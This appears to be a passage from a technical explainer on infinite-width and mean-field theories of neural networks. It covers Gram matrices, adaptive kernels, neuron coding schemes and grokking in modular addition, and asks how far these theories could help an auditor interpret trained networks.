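The exact result does not apply to ordinary neural networks, because their posteriors over hidden values are not Gaussian. In a deep Gaussian process, the next layer depends on the hidden values only through their inner products. Conditioning on the labels multiplies the Gaussian prior by the exponential of a quadratic function, and the product is again Gaussian. In an ordinary network, the next layer receives the values after the nonlinearity. With ReLU and a single input, every negative value becomes 0, so the likelihood of the labels is the same for all negative values. The posterior therefore keeps the prior's shape below zero, and the labels change its shape only above zero.

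Yang and colleagues saw the effect in Bayesian networks 1,024 neurons wide. A more flexible distribution matched the Gram matrices of shallow networks, but a Gaussian approximation did not. The Gaussian approximation was still poor with four layers but worked well with 32. The deeper network had weaker nonlinearities to keep its overall behaviour comparable to that of the shallower one, so each layer needed to move only a little from its Gaussian prior.

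*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) also scales up the loss in proportion to the width and obtains non-Gaussian hidden values. A version of the trade-off in the objective still holds for networks, but the Gram matrices alone no longer give the penalty in closed form. Both analyses concern Bayesian posteriors, so neither directly describes a network trained by ordinary gradient descent.

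### What a Gram matrix keeps and loses

Unlike a fixed kernel, a deep kernel machine lets an auditor measure how much each layer has learned and see which inputs it has drawn together. The divergence compares a layer's Gram matrix with the one predicted from the layer below, which separates the layer's own contribution from what it inherits. Comparing individual entries of the two matrices shows which inputs the layer has made more similar. For example, if two photographs of dogs have a similarity of 0.9 where the prediction was 0.4, the layer learned to group them.

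The divergence is harder to interpret in the most accurate models, because a ν of 0.001 barely discourages changes that only fit noise. In a trained network, the divergence is infinite if there are more inputs than neurons in the layer, because the layer's Gram matrix then has no inverse. The auditor would have to use fewer inputs or add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

A more basic limit is that a Gram matrix determines the activations only up to rotation or reflection. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network is given four images. The table shows the layer's activations before the nonlinearity, both as they are and rotated by 45 degrees.

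| Image | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue car | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Red bird | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Blue bird | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

In the original layer, one neuron separates cars from birds and the other separates red from blue. After the rotation, the first neuron is positive for red cars, negative for blue birds and zero for blue cars and red birds. The inner products are the same in both versions, so we cannot tell from the Gram matrix which pair of neurons the network has.

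The Gram matrix keeps everything that a linear readout could find, because penalised linear regression on the activations depends only on their inner products. An auditor who labels the images as cars or birds can therefore test whether the layer represents that difference, but has to think of the property first. The matrix does not show what a single neuron or direction means, and the auditor cannot use it to switch one off and observe the effect.

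A deep Gaussian process loses nothing by this, because once the Gram matrix is known, its hidden units are independent draws from one Gaussian and no unit has a distinct role. A network's nonlinearity, however, acts on each neuron separately. Yang and colleagues note that reordering the neurons therefore leaves the network equivalent, but other rotations generally do not. If we apply ReLU to the values in the table, the inner product between the red car and the blue car is 1 for the original neurons and 0 for the rotated ones. The deep kernel machine's 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that a model can classify small photographs well without individually meaningful neurons, though trained networks may still have them.

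Examining similarities one pair at a time can also miss learning. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) analyse a Bayesian network with one hidden layer under standard scaling, without copied labels. They let the number of training examples grow in proportion to the width. Each entry of the Gram matrix changes only by an amount of order 1/width, but the changes follow the labels and add up.

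For example, a hidden layer might have 1,000 neurons and receive 1,000 images in two equal classes, with activations that have mean square 1 and are initially unrelated between images. If training raises every similarity within a class by 0.001 and lowers every similarity between classes by 0.001, the squared distance between the two class averages doubles from 4 to 8. The weights entering each hidden neuron also become correlated in a way that depends on the data. But the network's average prediction is still that of Gaussian process regression with the original kernel, apart from a rescaling. An auditor who looked only at predictions or single pairs of images would conclude that the hidden layer had learned nothing.

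## Trained networks whose layers adapt to the task

The deep kernel machine learns its Gram matrices because Yang and colleagues replaced the network with a deep Gaussian process and used N copies of every label. Making an ordinary network's output weights shrink faster as the width grows is a smaller change, and it also forces the hidden layers to adapt to the labels, even at infinite width.

### Two ways to scale the output

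Let a network have one hidden layer of N neurons, and let its output weights aⱼ have variance 1 before training. The two scalings differ only in the factor in front of the sum:

standard scaling: f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))

mean-field scaling: f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))

Suppose N = 10,000 and each product aⱼφ(hⱼ) has a typical size of 1 and a random sign. Their sum then has a typical size of √N, or 100. Standard scaling divides this sum by 100, so the random network produces outputs of about 1. Training can change the output by 1 by shifting each product by 0.01 on average, which barely changes any neuron.

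Under mean-field scaling we divide by 10,000, and the random network's output is only about 0.01. To produce an output of 1, the products must average 1, which is possible only if activations and output weights align across the whole layer. Training therefore has to change the neurons substantially. Papers often call this kind of network rich and the first kind lazy.

Bayesian training needs two changes besides the new factor, as van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) explain in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*. Dividing by N weakens the loss gradients, so the training noise must also shrink by a factor of N to avoid overwhelming them. Shrinking the noise has the same effect as the N copies of the labels. The prior variance of the output weights must also fall as the training set grows, because otherwise those weights become large during training and undo the scaling.

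### Self-consistency

In a very wide layer, removing one neuron hardly changes the output. Each neuron therefore responds to a field that it barely influences, which is the network's errors on the training examples. But together the neurons produce the output, and so the errors. Dmitry and Lauren compare each neuron to a bakery that is affected by the economy but does not affect it on its own, even though the economy is made up of such businesses. In a self-consistent solution, the neurons' response to the field produces that same field.

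A network with one training input and no nonlinearity is small enough to solve by hand. Let the label be 2, the noise variance (after the rescaling above) 1, and the prior variance of both a and h 1. Call the remaining error e, so e = 2 − f. Each neuron's pair (a, h) then has a probability density proportional to

exp(−a²/2 − h²/2 + e·a·h)

The last term raises the density of neurons whose a and h have the same sign. The network's output f is the average of a·h under this density, which gives f = e/(1 − e²).

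If the error were 0.5, the neurons would produce an output of 0.67, which leaves an error of 1.33. If it were 0.8, they would produce 2.22 and overshoot the target. The two conditions agree only at e = 0.689, where the output is 1.31 and the mean square of h has risen from 1 to 1.90. Under standard scaling with 10,000 neurons and the same noise, the output is 1.00 and the mean square of h changes by less than 0.0001.

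With more training examples, the field has one error for each example, and every hidden layer of a deep network has its own field, which depends on the layers above. The neurons in a layer are independent given the field, but they can still divide up a task because the field depends on what all of them already do.

### Training one layer at a time

Before these equations were available for general networks, Ben-David and Ringel found a different way to fit layers to the labels. They start with the lowest layer and treat everything above it as a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. For each training example in turn, they predict its label by regression on all the others, using the lowest layer's activations as inputs. The sum of the squared errors is the layer's loss:

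loss = Σₙ ([K⁻¹y]ₙ / [K⁻¹]ₙₙ)²

K is the kernel matrix of the network above, computed from the activations, and y holds the labels. Gradient descent on this loss trains the layer, which then stays frozen while the next layer trains.

For two examples with similarity c and self-similarity 1, the loss is 2(1 − c)² if both labels are 1, and 2(1 + c)² if the labels are 1 and −1. Training therefore makes inputs with the same label more similar and inputs with different labels less similar. With more examples, the benefit of making two inputs more similar depends on the whole dataset because of the inverse matrix.

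The derivation assumes that Gaussian process regression approximates what the upper layers would learn in ordinary training. It also assumes that layers do not co-adapt, meaning that a layer does not depend on the particular weights of the layers above it. The table compares the resulting test accuracies with those of ordinary end-to-end training and of networks with random hidden layers and a trained output layer.

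| Dataset and training images | Hidden layers × width | Layer by layer | End to end | Random hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 3 × 1,000 | 53.8% | 53.1% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 3 × 1,000 | 43.7% | 44.7% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 5 × 2,000 | 47.5% | 45.4% | 34.3% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 2 × 2,000 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 3 × 1,000 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
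| MNIST digits 1 and 7, 2,000 | 3 × 20 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 93.5% |

The layer-wise loss produces useful hidden layers, since they outperform random ones by up to 16 percentage points. The near-ties with end-to-end training are harder to interpret, because most of the end-to-end figures come from Lee and colleagues' earlier experiments, and because Ben-David and Ringel took the few parameters of each kernel from a network they had already trained end to end. All the networks were fully connected.

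Ben-David and Ringel tested whether end-to-end training shapes the hidden layers in the same way by computing each layer's loss during ordinary training of the smallest network in the table. All three losses fell with the training error and ended close to it. This is good evidence of the same effect in a small network that distinguishes ones from sevens, but there is no comparable test on a harder task. There is also a tension in the method, because each layer's loss assumes that the kernel above it is fixed, but the procedure then trains the layers that the kernel represents.

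### Corrections for a finite number of channels

Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self-consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, treat feature learning as a consequence of finite width. The outputs of a random network with finitely many channels are not exactly Gaussian. Naveh and Ringel show that for large training sets, these departures change the average prediction of a trained network to

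Δ∗ + k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − Δ)

This is regression with the original fixed kernel on labels shifted by Δ, with a matching shift Δ∗ added back at the new input. The shift depends on the network's errors on the training examples, and those errors depend on the shift, so the solution must again be self-consistent. The labels change the kernel in the formula for the variance on the training set, but not in the formula for the average prediction.

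They tested the theory on a convolutional network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and no pooling, whose filters read non-overlapping windows of the input. A similar network with a single filter generated the labels. Without pooling, the fixed kernel cannot use weight sharing. If the input consists of 60 windows of 60 numbers each, the kernel needs on the order of 3,600 examples, although only 120 weights define the target. Trained networks with few channels did much better than the kernel on 650 examples, and the theory predicted their error closely. A simpler correction that kept only the leading term in one over the number of channels failed for such narrow networks.

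The learned filter is visible in a single network's weights only if the network is narrow enough. In one setting, the threshold was about 473 channels. In narrower networks, the covariance matrix of the hidden weights had one outlying eigenvalue, whose eigenvector overlapped with the target's filter. In wider networks, the eigenvalues looked like those of random weights, although an average over many trained networks would still contain a trace of the filter. An auditor who finds no outlying eigenvalue therefore cannot conclude that the network learned nothing.

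There is little evidence from realistic networks. Naveh and Ringel trained a small standard convolutional network on 16 to 64 CIFAR-10 images and confirmed that its outputs varied in a roughly Gaussian way between training runs. This supports an approximation the theory needs, but does not test the theory's predictions.

### Regression with a learned kernel

Under mean-field scaling, the labels change the kernel used for the prediction. In the one-input example, the mean square of h after training was 1.90. Using this as the kernel value in the regression formula, with noise variance 1, gives a prediction of 2 × 1.90 / (1.90 + 1) = 1.31, which matches the network's output. The kernel value before training was 1, which gives a prediction of 1.00.

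Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, prove the same relationship for deep nonlinear networks of infinite width. For Bayesian training with squared error, the prediction is

f(x) = Φ_L(x)ᵀ (Φ_L + I/β)⁻¹ y

Here Φ_L is the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer after training, Φ_L(x) lists the similarities of the new input to the training inputs in that layer, and 1/β is the noise variance. (The formulas in this section set the strength of weight decay to 1.) The Gram matrices follow from three conditions. In layer l, the list h of a neuron's inputs, one for each training example, has a density proportional to

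exp(−½ hᵀΦ_{l−1}⁻¹h − ½ φ(h)ᵀΦ̂_l φ(h))

The Gram matrix Φ_l is the average of φ(h)φ(h)ᵀ under this density. At the last hidden layer, the field is

Φ̂_L = −γ² (Φ_L + I/β)⁻¹ y yᵀ (Φ_L + I/β)⁻¹

and each lower layer's field follows from the layer above it. The first term of the density describes the Gaussian that the layer below would produce without labels, and the second brings in the labels through the field. The number γ sets the strength of feature learning. At γ = 0 the field vanishes and the fixed kernel returns. The one-input example has γ = 1, which gives a field of −0.474 and a mean square of 1/(1 − 0.474) = 1.90.

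In linear networks, as in linear deep kernel machines, the adaptation grows by a constant factor from layer to layer. Suppose the training inputs are orthogonal, so that the input kernel has strength 1 in every direction. With three hidden layers, γ = 1 and no noise, the kernel's strength in the direction of the labels is 1.38 in the first layer, 1.90 in the second and 2.63 in the third. All other directions keep strength 1. In a ReLU network with five hidden layers, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the last layer likewise aligned with the labels first as γ increased, followed by the layers below.

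Lauditi and colleagues derive a second kernel for gradient descent without noise, which is the neural tangent kernel at the end of training. The network's predictions equal those of regression with this kernel, provided that training includes weight decay, which gradually erases the contribution of the initial weights. In a test with 300 CIFAR-10 images and a network 5,000 neurons wide, the kernel formula matched the network's predictions when training included weight decay and failed when it didn't.

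This condition also clarifies Domingos's claim that every network trained by gradient descent is a kernel machine. In his version, the coefficient of each training example depends on the whole history of training, whereas in the adaptive version it depends only on the final kernel and the remaining errors. The adaptive version is much more useful because an auditor could calculate the coefficients from the finished network, the training data and the weight-decay setting.

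Both adaptive kernels also had lower test loss than the fixed NNGP kernel at most training set sizes. The task was to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, using one hidden layer and γ = 0.3. The fixed kernel did better in a narrow range of small training sets, because the adaptive kernels overfitted there.

The check is weaker for deep networks. Solving the equations takes a lot of computation, so for the five-layer network Lauditi and colleagues started the solver from the trained network's Gram matrices with some noise added, and the solver returned to the original matrices. This shows that the trained network satisfies the equations, but not that the equations could have predicted its layers from the data alone.

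Even a strongly adapted kernel may leave the prediction unchanged. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky find that training a linear network with one output adds a term proportional to f(x)f(x′) to its kernel, where f is the average prediction. Without noise, regression with this enlarged kernel still gives f, the same prediction as the fixed kernel. The networks had lower test error on three MNIST digits than the fixed-kernel Gaussian process, but only because their predictions varied less from one sample of the weights to another.

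### Where the neurons stop being Gaussian

The regression formula holds under mean-field scaling, but the activations are generally not Gaussian. Neurons can split into groups with different functions, and the Gram matrix does not show these groups.

A layer of 1,000 neurons can distinguish two classes in different ways. In one version, each class activates one neuron of its own with strength 22.4 (the square root of 500), and the other 998 neurons stay at zero. In another, each class activates its own half of the neurons with strength 1. In both versions, the Gram matrix divided by the width is 0.5 for two inputs of the same class and 0 for two inputs of different classes. Switching off one active neuron removes all information about a class in the first version, but only 0.2% of a class's signal in the second.

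Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call such an arrangement a coding scheme and show that the scheme depends on the nonlinearity. They sampled networks from the Bayesian posterior on tasks with two or three classes and found three schemes.

| Nonlinearity | Output weights across neurons | Response of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Gaussian | Every neuron responds to all classes, with varying strength |
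| Sigmoid | A few distinct values | Large groups of neurons share the same combination of classes |
| ReLU | A few very large values, the rest nearly equal | A few neurons respond to one class each, the rest hardly distinguish classes |

In one sigmoid network with three classes, the neurons fell into four groups. Three groups responded to two classes each, and a small fourth group responded to all three. The groups depended on details that have little to do with the images. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky raised the target output for wrong classes from 0.1 to 0.5, some groups disappeared and a new one formed. An auditor who found these groups would be right about what the neurons respond to, but might mistake the grouping for a property of the data.

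In the last layer of the sigmoid networks, neurons stayed in the same group throughout sampling, but in the first layer of a network with two hidden layers, they switched groups while the overall pattern stayed the same. A label such as "neuron 17 responds to classes 0 and 1" could therefore become outdated with further training, although a description of the groups would remain correct.

The codes carried over to new images when the task was easy. On three MNIST digits with 100 training images, test images activated the same groups as training images. On three CIFAR-10 classes with 100 training images, the codes appeared on the training images but not on the test images. A larger sigmoid network, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, reached 45% accuracy, below the 55.7% that Lee and colleagues got from a fixed ReLU kernel. The theory matches the sampled networks very well, but those networks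 are not strong image classifiers. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suggest that earlier researchers did not observe the codes because they require weight decay that depends on dataset size, which is uncommon in practice.

### Neurons trained alone against a finished network

An experiment can test self-consistency. If the field determines how neurons behave, a new neuron exposed to a trained network's field should end up like one of the network's own neurons, even if it doesn't interact with other new neurons.

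Dmitry and Lauren tested this on a network with one hidden layer, a two-dimensional input and a bounded, sigmoid-like nonlinearity. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so they could plot it as a point in the plane. After training, the points formed a clover leaf, whereas Gaussian weights would have formed a round or oval cloud. They then took 2,048 randomly initialised neurons and trained each one separately to improve on the finished network's output. These neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a new network that combined them had a loss very similar to the original's.

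As a control, Dmitry and Lauren repeated the procedure with the field of a network that behaved more like a Gaussian process. This time the new neurons did not reproduce the network's distribution, so the agreement in the first experiment was not automatic. An auditor could use the same procedure to test whether a mean-field description fits a particular layer.

The experiment used unlimited training data and an input small enough to plot. Dmitry and Lauren judged by eye how well the two clouds matched. They point out that networks with one hidden layer are a special case, because in deeper networks the fields of different layers depend on each other.

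### Learning at finite and infinite width

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that under mean-field scaling, any ability described by the theory of infinitely many neurons is also available to some finite network, at least when depth is fixed. The networks' inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and "polynomial" means at most a fixed power of d. For a family of target functions, one for each d, the following three statements are equivalent.

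- An infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to within a small error.

Networks in the fixed-kernel limit do not meet this standard. For example, small networks can compute certain parities, which are products of a chosen subset of the inputs, but networks in the fixed-kernel limit need more than polynomially many examples to learn them.

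The proof measures the difficulty of a target by its reduced entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random network of width N fits the target, divided by N. If random networks with 1,000 neurons fit a target with probability e^(−5,000), the reduced entropy at that width is 5. Vaintrob and Hänni take its limit as N goes to infinity and show that the three statements hold exactly when this limit is polynomial in d.

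They turn a small network into a wide one by replacing each neuron with many slightly varied copies. The wide network computes nearly the same function, and there are enough such networks to keep the reduced entropy low. To get from the infinitely wide network to a small one, they sample a polynomial number of its neurons. This is difficult because training has shaped the neurons' distribution, and the information from the data could be spread thinly over a huge number of directions in the layer.

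Vaintrob and Hänni therefore split each layer's kernel into directions with large and small eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. They preserve the neurons' behaviour in the few directions with large eigenvalues, which they call "active". In the remaining "lazy" directions, they replace what the neurons learned with fresh random values and show that the output barely changes. The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinite one on every possible input.

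This result is encouraging for interpretability because it shows that what each layer learns lies in a limited number of directions. But the limit is only polynomial, so there could still be far too many directions for a person to examine. The theorem also does not show whether any directions correspond to concepts that people would recognise.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most networks in use. The inputs must be Boolean and uniformly distributed, and the nonlinearity must be bounded, which rules out ReLU. Learning means sampling from a Bayesian posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms reach it. Learnability is measured by the number of examples needed, not computing time, so a target that is learnable in this sense might still take too long to learn.

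Depth is the most serious restriction, because the exponents in the bounds grow with the number of layers. If the bound on the width were d raised to the power of twice the depth, a network with 100 inputs would need at most 10⁸ neurons per layer at depth 2, but up to 10⁴⁰ at depth 10. For deep networks, the theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the size of the equivalent small network.

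## Modular addition

Addition modulo a prime number P is a small task for which researchers know what a trained network's learned directions mean. Given two numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1, the network must return the remainder of a + b after division by P. For P = 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2. Interpretability researchers have worked out the algorithm that trained networks use, and theorists have calculated what a fixed kernel and an adapting network would each learn, so we can compare their accounts directly.

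### A late jump in test accuracy

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo P = 113. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes just before 4. They trained the main network, which had one layer with 512 neurons, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

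The network fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, while its test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 passes, test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. This delayed change from memorising to generalising is called grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Grokking needs limited data and some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 passes.

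### Adding with cosines

By inspecting the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. It picks a few frequencies k, each of which gives an angle w = 2πk/P, and represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b, then combines the two numbers with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

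From these values, the output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. It then adds the scores for the different frequencies.

To compute 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, we place the numbers 72 degrees apart on the circle. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for the sum, which is the point at 144 degrees, the position of 2. The sum needs no separate reduction modulo 5, because adding 5 is a full turn of the circle and leads back to the same point.

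| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

A second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. With P = 113 and one frequency, the lead would be less than 0.002 because neighbouring numbers are so close together on the circle.

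The main network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. In four repeat runs, deleting the important frequencies made the networks perform worse than random guessing. These interventions are strong evidence that the networks use the algorithm.

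The repeat runs settled on different frequencies, so which frequencies a network learns depends on its random starting weights. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found some transformers that use this "clock" algorithm and others that use a related one called "pizza".

Once they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could trace how the algorithm had developed during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied steadily more on these frequencies, while test accuracy barely changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely, but notes that they typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda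 and colleagues could not predict when the jump in test accuracy would come.

### What a fixed kernel learns

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) analyses a simpler network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. It derives the network's kernel at infinite width with random weights. Up to a constant factor, the similarity of two input pairs is 12 if they match in both positions, 6 if they match in one, and 4 if they match in neither.

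This kernel contains no information about sums. Modulo 5, the pair (3, 4) is equally similar to (0, 2), which has the same sum, and (0, 0), which has a different one. The fixed kernels of other fully connected networks have the same problem with this input format, since they depend only on how many numbers two pairs share.

Suppose we train the regression without noise on 24 of the 25 pairs for P = 5, leaving out 3 + 4, whose sum modulo 5 is 2. The label is 0.8 for the correct answer and −0.2 for the others. For the missing pair, the regression scores the correct answer −0.29 and each wrong answer 0.07, so it ranks the correct answer last. The most similar training pairs have 3 as the first number or 4 as the second, and none of them sums to 2, because each sum occurs only once for a given first or second number.

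The regression reproduces all 24 training labels perfectly, so it has memorised the table without learning to add. Rubin and colleagues explain that the kernel gives equal prior weight to (P − 1)² independent functions, and the target is a combination of some of them. For P = 113 there are 12,544 functions, so the regression needs almost all 12,769 pairs in the table. Dmitry and Lauren likewise say that Gaussian process methods learn only memorising circuits in this task, at least in the regimes studied so far.

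A layer that contains the cosines and sines of w(a + b) has a much better kernel. For P = 5, with both frequencies included, the similarity of two pairs is 2 if their sums agree and −0.5 if they don't. Regression with this kernel needs only five of the 25 pairs, one for each sum. The final prediction can therefore still be a Gaussian process regression, but the network first has to learn the kernel, which takes more data.

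If such a layer uses only a few frequencies, an auditor could recover them by applying a Fourier transform to its Gram matrix, because the similarity of two pairs rises and falls in waves as the difference between their sums grows. But the auditor would first have to think of sorting the pairs by their sums.

### How the neurons leave the Gaussian phase

Rubin and colleagues use squared error, Bayesian training and mean-field scaling, so each neuron responds independently to an error that the neurons jointly produce. Adding the same number to every a, modulo P, only shifts the answers. This symmetry further simplifies the calculation by separating the weights into waves of different frequencies that can be analysed one at a time.

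Consider one frequency in one neuron, and let s be the squared strength of the wave in its weights for a. At the solutions that matter, the wave in its weights for b has the same strength. Up to a constant, the negative log-probability of s is

P · (s − g s² + c s³)

We can call this the loss for s. The first term comes from weight decay. The second is the benefit of reducing the error, and g is larger when more error remains and when the noise is lower. The third comes from an extra penalty, with strength c, that Rubin and colleagues added to stop the weights from growing without limit.

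The benefit starts with s² because a neuron helps only if it responds to both numbers. When it squares the sum of its two waves, the product of the a-wave and the b-wave is the only part that depends on a + b. Slightly strengthening very weak waves brings almost no benefit, but weight decay penalises the change immediately, so the cost function always has a minimum at zero strength. For larger g, it also has a minimum at a nonzero strength. The table compares the two minima for P = 113 and c = 1/4, ignoring their widths.

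| Benefit g | Strength s at the second minimum | Cost compared with zero | Odds of a strong wave against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 36 | 1 to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0 | even |
| 1.1 | 2.37 | −54 | 4 × 10²³ to 1 |

A small change in g takes strong waves from almost impossible to almost certain, and very few neurons have waves of intermediate strength. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Condensation is another example, in which water vapour forms droplets at the density of liquid water, with no fluid of intermediate density.

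Before the transition, the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, and for large P the kernel is still the fixed kernel that cannot represent sums. After it, a neuron's weights at a given frequency lie either near zero or on a ring, because the wave's amplitude is fixed but its phase is free. The weights on the ring are the Fourier features, which cannot appear while a single Gaussian describes the neurons, because no single Gaussian has this shape. Rubin and colleagues describe the new distribution as a mixture of Gaussians.

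The neurons also don't all change at once. When some of them develop waves, the error falls, which lowers g and makes further waves less likely. As the noise decreases, g therefore stays close to 1 over a range of noise levels while the fraction of neurons with strong waves grows. In a calculation with P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, this mixed phase begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error falls by 30% in between. At lower noise, nearly all the weights have left the minimum at zero.

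### What the theory predicts and what was measured

Dmitry and Lauren present this work as a complete explanation of the modular addition network, verified to extremely high precision, which also predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking occurs. The paper supports a narrower claim. Its modular addition calculation uses a training set that contains every pair, so there are no test pairs and no data fraction to predict. Rubin and colleagues trigger the transition by lowering the noise. They find that the resulting waves are consistent with an exact solution that Gromov published in 2023, but they report no measurements of their own on networks trained on modular addition.

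Rubin and colleagues took their measurements on a different task, in which the target depends on one direction among 150 inputs and has a linear and a cubic part. For this task, the theory's predictions depend on the number of examples and the noise variance only through their ratio. With 3,000 examples, the formula gives a transition at a noise variance of 0.18, so 1,500 examples should be enough at half that variance. Networks trained on 3,000 examples began to learn the cubic part at around 0.18. As the networks and the data were scaled up together, the change became sharper and the distribution of the weights moved closer to the prediction. A fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

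The theory's main approximation treats the data as unlimited, which removes the gap between training and test performance. Rubin and colleagues therefore trained networks on only 600 examples to check that real grokking still occurs. In networks 700 neurons wide, the test loss dropped suddenly after a long delay. This supports the link they draw between the transition and grokking, but again only for the cubic task.

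Even for modular addition, the theory covers only part of what Nanda and colleagues found. It gives every frequency the same distribution of weights, whereas each trained transformer used only a handful of frequencies. It also averages over the output weights, so it leaves out how the output layer combines the neurons' waves into scores.

Researchers still disagree about the type of transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including one that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, and argues that a delayed, sharp improvement does not by itself establish a first-order transition. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that a basic mean-field theory of Bayesian networks predicts roughly when feature learning begins but greatly underestimates how much it then improves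 generalisation. Their theory matched the measured learning curves only after they added a mechanism that gives increasing weight to inputs that have already proved useful to the network.

### Limits as a source of models

Dmitry and Lauren argue from this case that if an interpretation has to compare the network with an idealised model, interpretability needs a large collection of such models, and infinite-width limits are one place to find them. Their existing example is sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features, an idealisation borrowed from compressed sensing. They think a mean-field analysis would have produced the explanation of modular addition "for free" if Nanda had never found it.

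That is plausible for the waves, because they follow from the symmetry of the task and the neurons' response to the error. But nobody has tested it, because Gromov and Nanda et al. had already published the solution when Rubin et al. did their calculation. An analyst without that solution would have to choose the right quantity to track, which is much easier when the task has an obvious symmetry.

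In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect learning theory and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside trained networks, to help each other. They compare learning theory to physics and interpretability to biology. Interpretability gives theorists concrete phenomena to explain, such as Fourier features in algebraic tasks. Theory could explain how mechanisms form during training and test assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave implicit, for example that features correspond to directions in the activations, or that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs.

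Modular addition shows why such tests are useful. The first assumption holds, since Nanda and colleagues found directions for the cosine and sine of the sum at each important frequency. But the second fails because every frequency contributes to nearly every answer, so an auditor who searched this network for rarely active features would be using the wrong model.

### Toy tasks, Bayesian training and shallow networks

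The main reservation is that modular addition has a short exact solution, a finite table of inputs and a symmetry that reduces a problem with hundreds of weights per neuron to one equation. Recognising a dog or continuing a sentence has none of these properties. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this task.

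Bayesian training is less of a concern here because gradient descent also produces Fourier features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* derives them for a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. The network learns one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest in the encoding of the numbers, and the neurons form groups that share a frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks through training to the finished algorithm. Dmitry and Lauren add that Bayesian and gradient-based experiments often find similar structures. However, this agreement covers only which features form. The noise level at which a Bayesian network changes does not translate directly into a number of training steps.

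The theory's networks are also shallow. Dmitry and Lauren say that extensions to more layers exist, but expect these extensions to work best for shallow networks or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. *Assign and Add* (2026) provides some evidence for the second case. It studies a transformer that must look up variables' values before adding them, and finds a second-layer neuron that matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly. The formula thus helped explain part of a larger network, although that network was still small and its task included modular addition.

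### A partial change of mind

In *Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post about *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the reviewer objected that this kind of theory had produced few practical results and offered "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone to audit one. The theory of modular addition partly answers this objection, because it can be used to derive the kind of wave that a network's neurons will contain. But finding the frequencies that a particular network uses still requires looking at its weights.

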